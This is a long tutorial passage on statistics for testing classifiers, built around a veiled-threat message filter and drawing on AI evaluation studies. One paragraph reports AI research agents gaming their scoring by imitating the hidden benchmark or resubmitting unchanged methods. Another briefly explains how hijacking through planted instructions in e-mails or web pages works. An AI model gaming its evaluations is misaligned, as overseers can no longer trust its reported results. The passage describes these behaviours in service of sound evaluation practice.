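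A second detector can help estimate how many threats the first one missed. Suppose the first detector finds 320 veiled threats and the second finds 200, including 160 that the first also found. If the two detectors succeed and fail independently, the first has found about 80% of all veiled threats, so there are about 400 in total. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then catching a second sample. But two detectors trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same messages, which makes the estimate too low. If the first detector had found 190 of the second's 200, the estimate would have been about 337.

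### When a sample contains no failures

The figure of 597 comes from a shortcut called the rule of three, which starts from the formula (1 − p)^n for the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

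For 5,000 messages, the limit is 3 / 5,000, or 0.06%. For 995,000 messages, 0.06% is 597. The rule applies only when the sample contains no failures. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7 / n.

Kaur uses the exact version of this calculation and finds that a test of 520 prompts with no harmful responses sets an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the rate of harmful responses. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's comparison, the limit is one in 701. If the filter's developers had labelled 2,100 random messages and found no missed veiled threats, they could have ruled out rates above one in 701, but the true rate is about one in 4,200.

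An upper limit always follows from a sample without failures, but it may be too high to influence anyone's decision. Kaur therefore also asks how far such a sample should change a person's belief, comparing an unacceptable failure rate p with an acceptable rate of half that size. The number of independent trials without a failure that is needed to multiply the odds in favour of the acceptable rate by a factor F is:

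n ≈ ln(F) / (p / 2)

| Unacceptable rate | Trials to double the odds | Trials to multiply them by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, a test that finds no failures cannot double the odds that the failure rate is acceptable when the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should then look for other evidence instead of asking for larger tests of this kind. By Kaur's figures, such a test can still be strong evidence about more common failures. If 520 trials produce no failures, the odds increase by a factor of about 14 when the unacceptable rate is 1%, but only 1.3 when it is 0.1%.

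A classifier that fails at the acceptable rate of 0.5% has only about a 10% chance of getting through 458 trials without a failure, so the table does not show how many trials a good classifier will pass. Developers should usually expect some failures and choose a sample large enough to estimate the rate from them.

All these numbers depend on the draws being independent. If one person sends 30 similar threats in a day, the filter will probably catch or miss most of them together, so they provide less information than 30 independent cases. Sampling over several weeks helps, since a single day may be unusual.

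A failure rate also needs a clear unit of counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023. The company took five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful response. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A moderation team similarly has to choose whether to count missed messages or the people who received them.

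### Methods for very rare events

Engineers who study structures that almost never collapse have developed ways to estimate tiny probabilities without waiting for a failure. One of these methods, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to language models that sometimes produce extremely long answers. Their version, RareTrap, estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) or more in response to a random prompt:

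1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer. Each prompt comes from 200 random numbers, which a fixed rule converts into 40 tokens from another model's vocabulary.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers had 878 tokens, so about 10% of random prompts lead to at least that many.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind these 100 prompts and send the new prompts to the model. Accept a change only if the answer still has at least 878 tokens, and otherwise keep the earlier prompt. A further rule keeps the changed numbers in line with the original distribution. After 900 such attempts, there are again 1,000 prompts, all with answers of at least 878 tokens.
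4. Keep the longest tenth again and repeat. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current set reaches 20,000 tokens. In the fourth set, 33.5% did.

The probability is the product of the shares at each stage:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 queries. The same number of random draws would have produced only one or two such answers, too few for a useful estimate. In four other settings where the researchers could also measure the rate directly, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with the direct measurement. The researchers do not claim the method is accurate for much rarer events.

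The result is a probability for these random prompts, which are unlike the ones people write. Claude's provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to it. The results also varied greatly with the vocabulary the tokens came from. One Nvidia model gave extremely long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues say that their estimates should be used to compare models on the same prompts and do not show how often the behaviour occurs in use.

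RareTrap and the method by Reichherzer and colleagues were built for the outputs of language models, and neither transfers easily to the message filter. Subset simulation needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. The filter's own score might work, with lower scores for threats counting as worse failures. But someone would have to check after every change to a message that it was still a veiled threat. The changes would also have to follow the natural distribution of veiled threats, which nobody can write down.

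### How prevalence affects precision

Even a detector that does well on a balanced test can be wrong about most of the messages it flags if the thing it looks for is rare. Its precision depends on the prevalence as well as on its error rates:

precision = (prevalence × share caught) / (prevalence × share caught + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect in a related field. An AI agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in, for example, an e-mail or web page it reads. Detectors look for signs of this in records of what the agent did. In earlier studies whose test sets mixed attacked and ordinary records, between 16% and 86% of the records were attacks or anomalies, and no study varied that share.

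One of their own detectors had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%. About half of the test records were attacks, which gives a precision of about 80%. If only 2% of records were attacks, the precision would be:

(0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076

An analyst would see about 12 false alarms for every real attack. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the precision would be 0.4%. Another detector had a slightly larger area (0.936), but its false-alarm rate was only 4.5%. Although it caught fewer attacks (68.2%), its precision at 2% prevalence was three times as high (23.8%).

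Precision also depends on which harmless inputs are in the test set. The first detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records but 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless records were ordinary and 3.9% if all were designed to look suspicious. Similarly, a filter could have a much lower false-alarm rate when tested on everyday small talk than on angry but harmless messages.

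The formula changes only the prevalence and assumes that the other two rates stay the same in use. Abbasi and colleagues measured those rates on records written by a language model. One detector that read the full text had an area under the curve of 0.999 on these records but 0.520, close to chance, on records from a different benchmark. It had apparently learned patterns specific to the language model's writing.

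The detector in the search example is much better than these but still has low precision. It finds 320 of the 400 veiled threats and also selects 4,680 of the other 999,600 messages, a false-alarm rate of 0.47%. On a test with equal numbers of veiled threats and other messages, 99.4% of its selections would be correct, compared with only 6.4% in use.

Testers sometimes reverse the calculation and estimate the prevalence from the share of messages a detector selects:

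prevalence = (share selected − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

For rare failure modes, the formula needs an extremely accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. The detector selects 0.5% of messages and catches 80% of veiled threats. With its true false-alarm rate of 0.468%, the formula gives the correct 400 veiled threats a day. An estimate of 0.40% would give about 1,260 a day, and an estimate of 0.50% would give none.

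## Building held-out tests for a fix

Suppose the developers of the message filter retrain it on generated veiled threats. The new version will catch nearly all the threats it trained on, because its training included the correct labels for them. The developers need a held-out test to find out whether it also catches veiled threats it has never seen. This is a set of cases that nobody working on the fix sees and no step of the fix uses.

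Automatic program repair has the same problem. A repair tool edits a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, but the program can pass them and still be incorrect. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, ran two such tools on faulty programs from a beginners' programming course. Each exercise had two sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the assignment and one generated by a program from a correct solution. The tools worked with the instructor's tests, and the researchers kept only repairs that passed every test the tool had used. The median repaired program passed 75% of the generated tests. If a program had already passed most of the instructor's tests before repair, the tools were more likely to break working parts of it than to fix faulty ones.

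Repairs built on more of the instructor's tests did better on the generated tests. When the researchers built repairs on the generated tests and checked them on the instructor's, the repairs did much worse, so the result depended on the source of the tests used for the repair. The students' own corrections also failed some of the independent tests, so the problem is not limited to automatic tools. The exercises had model solutions of only 13 to 24 lines, and the figures for larger programs may differ.

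### Preparing the test

The developers first describe the failure mode precisely enough that a stranger could write new cases without seeing theirs. For the filter, a veiled threat might be defined as a message meant to make the recipient fear harm from the sender, without saying what the harm is. The description should list the kinds of veiled threat the developers know about, such as showing knowledge of someone's routine ("I know what time your daughter leaves school"), recalling a misfortune ("Remember your brother's car?") and feigning concern ("I'd hate for you to have an accident"). It should also settle doubtful cases, such as a friend writing "Be careful, he knows where you live", which is a warning rather than a threat.

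Developers split the test suite before anyone starts on the fix. A developer who reads all 500 cases in a suite and then sets 200 aside has learned from those 200 and will tend to write training data that resembles them. The same problem arises when a language model writes the training data from a prompt that contains test cases. Near-duplicates should go on the same side of the split.

The developers also write down in advance what result will count as a pass. The fix might pass if the miss rate on natural veiled threats falls by at least 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate on harmless messages that resemble veiled threats rises by no more than 5 points. Without such a rule, developers who get mixed results can decide afterwards that only the good ones mattered. The rule also has to cover the filter's threshold, because lowering the threshold reduces misses on any set of threats.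 The developers could set the new filter's threshold before the test so that it flags no more ordinary messages than the old filter did.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used strict rules of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that correct ten kinds of failure in language models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before seeing any results, and could not change the description afterwards. The researchers rejected a method, whatever its safety score, if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three tests of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. When a test has few questions, the interval is wide, so a method that causes a real decline can still pass.

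Finally, the people who write the training data must not see the test. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents' access to the held-out data, and never told them which benchmark it came from. They found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. Some agents, for example, built training data to imitate the benchmark used for scoring, or resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. People can do something similar without meaning to. A developer who knows that the test includes threats about pets will probably add some to the training data. In a small team, one person can hold the test and return only the totals, though the others can still learn something about the test if they ask for totals often enough.

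### Levels of separation

A test case can differ from the training cases in some ways and match them in others, so the term "held-out" is imprecise by itself. The table lists levels of separation between test and training cases, from weakest to strongest, with invented miss rates for the filter after the fix.

| Test cases | Miss rate after the fix | Claim that a low miss rate supports |
|---|---|---|
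| The training cases themselves | near 0% | The filter has learned its training cases |
| Rewordings, from a random split of the suite | 10% | It catches the same threats with some words changed |
| Held-out templates | 22% | It catches new phrasings from the same generator |
| A second generator or author | 30% | It does not depend on one writer's habits |
| A sub-kind absent from training | not measured | It has learned something that veiled threats have in common |
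| Natural veiled threats, collected independently | 35% | It catches the veiled threats that people send |

The random split gives the best result because the two halves contain the same templates. If "I know what time your [relative] leaves [place]" produced 20 cases, about half ended up in the training data. The filter can catch the rest by recognising the first five words.

The developers should also run the old filter on every test, because the tests differ in difficulty. The old filter missed 90% of the suite and 60% of natural veiled threats, so the fix removed 89% of the misses on the random split but only 42% on natural data. The new filter's 30% miss rate on the second generator's cases is hard to interpret without the old filter's rate. If the old filter missed 90% of those cases, the fix worked well on them, but if it missed 35%, the fix barely helped. The miss rates also won't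 necessarily rise in the order of the table, since a second generator that writes very obvious threats could give a lower rate than the random split.

Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, compared results on a random split with results on sentences from new authors. Five people separately wrote templates for testing an in-house offensive-content classifier, all following the same description of what it should catch. The researchers then retrained the classifier five times, each time adding 60% of the sentences from one person's templates. They tested each version on the remaining 40% of that person's sentences and on the other four people's sentences.

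Before retraining, the classifier failed on 29.4% of the sentences, averaged over the five authors. Afterwards it failed on 0.8% of the held-out sentences from the same templates, a 97% reduction, but on 21.2% of those from other authors' templates, a 28% reduction. These averages are calculated from the published rates, which vary widely between pairs of authors. Training on the first author's templates cut failures on the third author's from 28.2% to 5.7%, but training on the third author's cut failures on the fourth's only from 26.4% to 26.1%. Developers who test a fix on only one other author's templates could see either result, so they should recruit several other authors.

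Test cases can also share a source with the training data without anyone noticing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public datasets to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The area under the ROC curve was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when he left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. This means that the share of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts put in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

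Performance probably fell because most of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier could therefore label a prompt correctly by identifying its dataset, and a separate model identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Part of the fall may come from the method, because the 0.912 pools scores from separately trained classifiers, and these scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six that came with their own test sets. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

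Fomin left out one source at a time to test new classifiers, and the same method works just as well for a fix. It is easiest with many sources. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose training data came from 74 open-source language models, and a developer with that many generators could reserve ten for testing. Using varied material to develop the fix also seems to help. When the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment optimised their methods for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. With three to five benchmarks from different sources, the leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

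Natural cases offer the strongest test of a fix, but only if they are independent of it. If the developers gave the generator a few dozen real veiled threats to imitate, those threats cannot go into the test. User complaints are also unsuitable, because they contain only threats the old filter missed.

The other difficulty is the amount of labeling needed for a precise estimate. If the new filter misses 14 of 40 natural veiled threats, its estimated miss rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 52%. Reducing the standard error to 3 percentage points takes about 250 such threats. Veiled threats make up 6.4% of the messages selected by the simple detector described earlier, so people would have to label about 3,900 of those messages to find 250.

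### Counting templates instead of cases

The design effect described earlier also limits held-out tests made from templates. Suppose the 500 generated threats came from 25 templates with 20 cases each, and the correlation ρ between the filter's results on two cases from the same template is 0.5. The formula then gives:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5

The 500 cases are equivalent to about 48 independent ones (500 / 10.5). If all 500 were in the test and the filter missed 22% of them, the standard error would be 6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 500 independent cases.

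Some of the templates have to go into the training data, which reduces the effective size of the test set further. With 15 templates for training and 10 for testing, the 200 test cases are equivalent to 19 independent ones. The 95% interval around the miss rate of 22% then runs from about 3% to 41%, which is so wide that we can hardly distinguish a fix that works on nearly all new phrasings from one that fails on a third of them.

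The table shows how the effective number of cases depends on the design when ρ is 0.5.

| Templates | Cases from each | Total cases | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 42 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 48 |
| 25 | 200 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 333 |

With 25 templates and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of cases can never exceed 25 / ρ, or 50. People who check labels by hand could stop at five cases per template and lose very little. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, each template author wrote only 18 to 25 templates, at about five to seven an hour. Each author's templates produced tens of thousands of sentences.

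Testers can estimate the uncertainty correctly without knowing ρ. If every template has the same number of cases, they can calculate the miss rate for each template, take the standard deviation of those rates and divide it by the square root of the number of templates. In the example, the 25 rates would have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which gives a standard error of about 30 / √25 = 6 points. A spread that large means the filter catches nearly everything from some templates and hardly anything from others.

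The developers can test on all 25 templates by rotating which ones they hold out. They divide the templates into five groups, train five versions of the filter, each without a different group, and test each version on the group left out of its training. The combined miss rate measures the method of fixing the filter rather than the final version, which will train on every template and may do a little better. The developers must not change the method between rounds, or the later rounds will benefit from what they learned in the earlier ones.

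The same arithmetic applies to generators and authors. A test from a single second author measures how the filter does on that author's writing, however many templates it contains, but not how much the result would vary with a third or fourth author.

### Sub-kinds that the fix never covered

No list of sub-kinds is complete, so developers who train a filter on veiled threats that mention routines or misfortunes, or that feign concern, will eventually meet a veiled threat of another kind. They can estimate how well the filter will detect it by holding each known sub-kind out of training in turn and testing the filter on it.

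Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) did this systematically in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*. They used published test suites for three tasks: deciding whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Each suite has several classes of functionality, such as negation or robustness to typing errors. Each class contains narrower functionalities. For example, one functionality in the negation class is that negating a positive statement makes it negative. Each functionality has many test cases, most of them made from templates or by altering existing texts.

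The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on ordinary data for each task and then on part of the suite. They ran four kinds of test:

1. new cases of functionalities that were in the training data;
2. cases of a functionality that they had left out of training, repeated for every functionality;
3. cases of a whole class that they had left out, repeated for every class;
4. ordinary data, such as film reviews for the first task.

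The paper reports the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the suite and the score on ordinary data. The approximate pass rates below were calculated backwards from that mean. They are for models trained first on ordinary data, then on a mixture of ordinary data and suite cases.

| Test | Positive or negative | Same meaning | Finding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite, before training on it | 61% | 63% | 56% |
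| New cases of trained functionalities | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Functionality left out | 89% | 70% | 58% |
| Whole class left out | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| Ordinary data, before | 91.7% | 91.3% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary data, after | 90.8% | 91.8% | 83.4% |

Training seems to have worked equally well for all three tasks when the model was tested on new cases of trained functionalities. Holding out whole functionalities or classes from training revealed differences that this test alone would have missed. For the first task, most of the gain carried over to untrained functionalities and some to untrained classes. For the second, little of it carried over to either. For the third, the model did about as well on untrained functionalities as it had before training, and somewhat worse on untrained classes.

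Even the strictest of these tests may overestimate how well the models generalize, since the left-out classes came from the same authors as the training classes and often used similar templates. But BERT is small by present standards, and larger models may transfer more between functionalities. In earlier work, the same two researchers found the same pattern in hate-speech detectors, which improved on new functionalities within a class they had trained on but not on other classes. Similarly, training the message filter on threats about daughters may help it detect threats about sons but not feigned concern.

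*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) combined several levels of separation in one experiment. The paper's tool, AdaVision, helps people search five billion web images for kinds of picture that a model gets wrong. Users found 30 such topics for a strong image classifier, five for each of six objects, including a lemon in tea, which the classifier often misclassified as consommé, and a witch flying on a broom. The researchers trained the classifier on 20 images from each of these "treatment topics" and tested it on 50 others from each. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same number of images found with plain descriptions such as "an image of lemon".

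| Test images | Accuracy before | After training on plain images | After training on treatment topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment topics, same image collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Treatment topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other failures on the same six objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Similar scenes with a different correct label | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

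The main result is the 18.6-point gain in the first row. The classifier already got most of these test images right, so they were not simply saved failures, and regression to the mean cannot explain a gain this large. But plain images of the same objects gave 9.9 of the 18.6 points, so over half the improvement required no knowledge of the failures.

The held-out images in the first row also illustrate the same 30 topics as the training images and come from the same collection. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but two different photographs of lemon tea can still look very similar. The gain was smaller, at 13.9 points, on images from Google, which came from outside the collection but covered the same topics.

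For the third row, the researchers used 12 topics that were not used in training, two for each object, and accuracy rose by 13.7 points. They call these failures conceptually unrelated to the treatment topics, which overstates the difference in some cases. "Lemon on waffle" is close to the treatment topic of lemon on a pancake, though others, such as a curling broom on ice, look more distant. All 12 share their correct labels with the training images, so a classifier that had merely become more likely to answer "lemon" or "broom" would also improve on them.

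### Contrast cases and control sets

Making the test threats more separate from the training data cannot reveal that a filter flags too much. A filter that flagged every message would catch every threat, whatever its template, author or sub-kind, including those in natural data. Developers can easily cause milder over-flagging by accident. If they add 500 veiled threats to the training data and many of them mention a child and a time of day, the filter may learn to flag any message that mentions both.

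To detect this, testers use contrast cases, inputs that resemble a failure case but have the opposite correct label. "I know what time your daughter leaves school, so I can pick her up" is a contrast case for the threat used earlier. Suppose the new filter flags 65% of messages that look like this, regardless of their meaning. It would miss 35% of veiled threats, as in the example, but it would also flag 65% of the contrast cases. A fix that worked as intended would flag far fewer of them.

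Luz de Araujo and Roth give an example of a model that learns the surface form of its training cases. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same, whereas "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. These pairs come from two functionalities with almost identical templates. A model that trains on only one of them may learn to give the same answer to every pair with that form, and so get every case of the other wrong. When the researchers left out the whole class, so that the model trained on neither functionality, it did better on such cases than when it trained on one of the two.

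The fourth row of the AdaVision table contains contrast cases, which Gao and colleagues call control topics. They chose 19 topics that resembled the treatment topics but had different correct labels. For example, they paired lemon tea with consommé, and a witch on a broom with a witch with a cauldron. If the classifier had learned to answer "lemon" for every bowl of yellow liquid, its accuracy on consommé would have fallen. Average accuracy on the control topics rose slightly, which is good evidence that the training did not replace one confusion with its opposite.

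Bhatt and colleagues asked their template writers for offensive sentences only, so any version of the classifier that flagged more sentences would have scored better on all five test sets. On an ordinary benchmark, the precision of the retrained versions stayed within one percentage point of the original's 79.75%, which is evidence against a general rise in false alarms. But that benchmark may contain few harmless sentences that look like the templates, so it could miss a rise in false alarms on those.

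To write a contrast case, a person or a language model can take a veiled threat and change as little as possible to make it harmless. Reviewers then label both messages without knowing which is which. Using the same writer for both prevents the style from revealing the label. Developers of safety classifiers already use such pairs. *SingGuard-NSFA* had its generators write each risky example together with a harmless one that shares its surface features, and trained on the pairs. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests classifiers on pairs of safe and unsafe examples.

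If pairs are used for both training and testing, both members of a pair must be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the training data will contain a near-copy of a test case with the opposite label, and a filter that copies the label of the most similar training message will get the test case wrong even if it would handle new messages well. Contrast cases need the same levels of separation as threats, because a filter trained on one generator's harmless messages about school runs may let those through and still flag similar messages written by other people.

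A control set contains cases unrelated to the fix, such as plain threats, small talk and messages in other languages, on which performance should not change. In the AdaVision experiment, the full ImageNet test served as the control set, and accuracy was 88.4% both before and after the fix.

Luz de Araujo and Roth show why a control set is needed. When they trained the answer-finding model on the suite alone in the second step, it passed about nine in ten new suite cases, but the share of its answers to ordinary questions that were exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. It had learned tricks such as always giving the first word of the passage, which passes a test that only checks whether the answer stays the same after a typing error. In another run, they trained the model that classifies texts as positive or negative only on cases of this kind, which check how the output changes and not whether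 the label is correct. It then labeled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, when 47% actually were.

Failures that large show up in a control set of any size, but detecting smaller ones takes more cases. If the fix raised the filter's miss rate on plain threats from 5% to 7%, a control set of 100 plain threats would contain two extra misses on average, too few to distinguish from chance. In use, the filter would miss 192 more plain threats a day, nearly twice the 100 veiled threats the fix newly catches.

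## Measuring what a fix gains and loses on natural data

Contrast cases and control sets can show that a fix has side effects. To decide whether to adopt the fix, developers also need to know how many natural messages the new filter handles better than the old one and how many it handles worse.

Suppose the old filter misses 240 of the day's 400 veiled threats and the new one misses 140, while both miss 480 plain threats. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate rises from 0.50% to 0.55% (the earlier grader example assumed 1%). Because there are 990,000 harmless messages a day, even this small increase raises false alarms from 4,950 to 5,445. The new filter catches 100 more threats a day and wrongly flags 495 more harmless messages, about five for each extra threat caught.

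The total number of errors increases from 5,670 to 6,065, so the filter's accuracy falls from 99.43% to 99.39%. The fix is still worthwhile if missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as flagging a harmless message. If a flag only sends the message to a moderator who needs 30 seconds to read it, the 495 extra false alarms add about four hours of work a day. If a flag suspends the sender's account, the operator may prefer the old filter.

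### Labelling only the disagreements

To measure these changes, developers should run both versions of the filter on the same stored messages. Comparing the old version's results in June with the new version's in July would mix the effect of the fix with changes in what people write.

Running both versions on the same messages also saves a great deal of labelling. A filter can only flag a message or let it through, so when the two versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong. These messages add the same number of errors to each version's total. The whole difference comes from the messages on which the versions disagree:

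change in errors = (disagreements in which the old version was right) − (disagreements in which the new version was right)

The formula still holds with three or more possible labels. The two versions can then give the same example different wrong labels, but these disagreements don't affect the result.

The table gives invented counts for one day.

| | Flagged only by the new filter | Flagged only by the old filter | Effect of the fix |
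|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled threats | 113 | 13 | 100 more caught |
| Plain threats | 50 | 50 | no change |
| Harmless messages | 900 | 405 | 495 more false alarms |
| All messages | 1,063 | 468 | 595 more flags |

People need to label only 1,531 of the 1,000,000 messages to fill in this table. A random sample of 1,531 messages would contain about 15 threats, and the filters would disagree on only two or three of the messages. When there are too many disagreements to label, people can label a random sample of them. For example, labelling 300 of the 1,063 messages in the first column would estimate the true number of newly caught threats (163) with a standard error of about 19.

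Labelling every message on which the two filters disagree shows how much the number of errors changed, but not the total. The developers learn that the new filter misses 100 fewer threats a day, but they can't tell whether misses fell from 720 to 620 or from 5,720 to 5,620, because the 557 threats that both filters miss are not among the labelled messages. To find the total, they still need to search the messages that neither filter flagged.

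Accurate labels are especially important here because messages on which the filters disagree are often borderline. In the test data for the injury classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues found that two people labelling the same snippet disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of those written to fool a classifier. Suppose reviewers get 5% of the 1,531 labels wrong. Most of the messages are harmless, so reviewers will mislabel more harmless messages as threats than threats as harmless. They will label as threats about 200 of the messages that only the new filter flagged and 80 of those that only the old filter flagged, so the gain will look like 120 threats instead of 100. Reviewers also shouldn't know which filter flagged a message.

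### A paired test

The developers also want to know whether the improvement on veiled threats could be due to chance. They collect 300 natural veiled threats that they did not use to build the fix and run both filters on all of them.

| | New filter catches | New filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter catches | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Old filter misses | 85 | 95 | 180 |
| Total | 195 | 105 | 300 |

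McNemar's test uses only the 95 threats on which the filters disagree. If the filters were equally good, each would be right about half the time on these threats. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

(newly caught − newly missed)² / (newly caught + newly missed) = (85 − 10)² / (85 + 10) = 5,625 / 95 = 59.2

If the two filters were equally good, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 59.2 less than once in a trillion tests, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

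The size of the improvement is usually more useful than the test statistic. The miss rate fell by 75 / 300, or 25 percentage points. With b newly caught threats, c newly missed ones and n threats in all:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(95 − 18.75) / 300 ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 31 points. The result would meet the rule suggested earlier, that the miss rate should fall by at least 20 points, but not a stricter rule that the whole interval must lie above 20.

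If the developers had tested each filter on a different sample, they would have needed about 550 threats per filter to get the same precision. Pairing helps because some threats are hard for both filters and others are easy for both, and this variation cancels out when the developers compare the filters on the same threats.

When there are only a few disagreements, testers should calculate the probability exactly, as they would for coin tosses. If two filters are equally good, five disagreements will all favour the same filter about 6% of the time, and six will do so about 3% of the time. With fewer than six disagreements, no result can be significant at the usual 5% level, however much better one filter is.

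### Comparing versions at the same false-alarm rate

Because lowering a threshold reduces misses without fixing anything, a fair comparison has to give both versions the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the developers try several thresholds on the same day's messages:

| Filter and threshold | False-alarm rate | Veiled threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old, original threshold | 0.50% | 240 |
| Old, slightly lower | 0.55% | 232 |
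| Old, much lower | 2.50% | 140 |
| New, as first tested | 0.55% | 140 |
| New, slightly higher | 0.50% | 149 |

With a much lower threshold, the old filter misses no more veiled threats than the new one, but it produces 24,750 false alarms a day instead of 5,445. A test containing only threats would not measure false alarms, and the lower threshold would even score better on it than the real fix, because lowering a threshold never turns a catch into a miss. On the 300 threats, the old filter would newly catch 75 and newly miss none, giving a McNemar statistic of 75, compared with 59.2 for the real fix.

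When both filters have a false-alarm rate of 0.55%, the new one misses 92 fewer veiled threats than the old one, so 8 of the original reduction of 100 came from flagging more messages. When both are at 0.50%, the new filter misses 91 fewer, with no increase in false alarms. The operator can consider separately whether to adopt the fix and whether to lower the threshold.

Setting the thresholds precisely takes a lot of data. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.50% will produce about 50 false alarms, give or take 7, in a sample of 10,000 harmless messages. A developer who uses this sample to set the new filter's threshold for a 0.50% rate could easily end up with a true rate of 0.55%. The sample should also be separate from the messages used for the final comparison.

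Matching the total number of flags is easier because it requires no labels. The old filter flags 14,230 messages a day, so the developers can adjust the new filter's threshold until it flags the same number. The number of messages flagged only by the new filter then equals the number flagged only by the old one, so every additional threat the new filter catches means one fewer false alarm. Reviewers only have to find out which of these two groups contains more threats.

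One version of a classifier can be better than another at a low false-alarm rate and worse at a high one, so developers should compare versions at the rate the operator intends to use. The area under the ROC curve averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no messaging service would tolerate.

### Harder to attack, but no better on ordinary stories

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided an early example of a fix that clearly worked against attackers but had no visible effect on natural data. They trained their first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then trained three more, each time adding a new kind of attack: 1,492 passages that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases of such passages by GPT-3, and 4,904 rewrites that contractors made with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's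 score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much they would lower it. The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for each attack they added, to keep the amount of training data constant. About 11% of the snippets in the final classifier's training data were attacks.

Contractors then attacked all four classifiers without knowing which one they were working on. The average time to find a failure with the tool doubled from 13 minutes to 26. In a smaller test without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The last classifier also caught many of the rewrites that had fooled earlier ones.

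Results on the random sample of 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, barely changed:

| Training data | Injuries missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets | 2 | 25.5% |
| + handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% |
| + rewrites made with the tool | 2 | 24.5% |

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training did not affect performance on ordinary data. They set each classifier's threshold as low as they could without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories that passed, which gave the classifiers similar but not identical false-alarm rates.

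This test could not have shown that the training helped, however large the benefit. The first classifier missed only two injuries, so the last one could have improved on two at most, and a significant result requires at least six disagreements between them. The test could have shown serious harm, since a classifier that missed the same two injuries and six more would have been significantly worse. The result is therefore good evidence that the training did no great damage.

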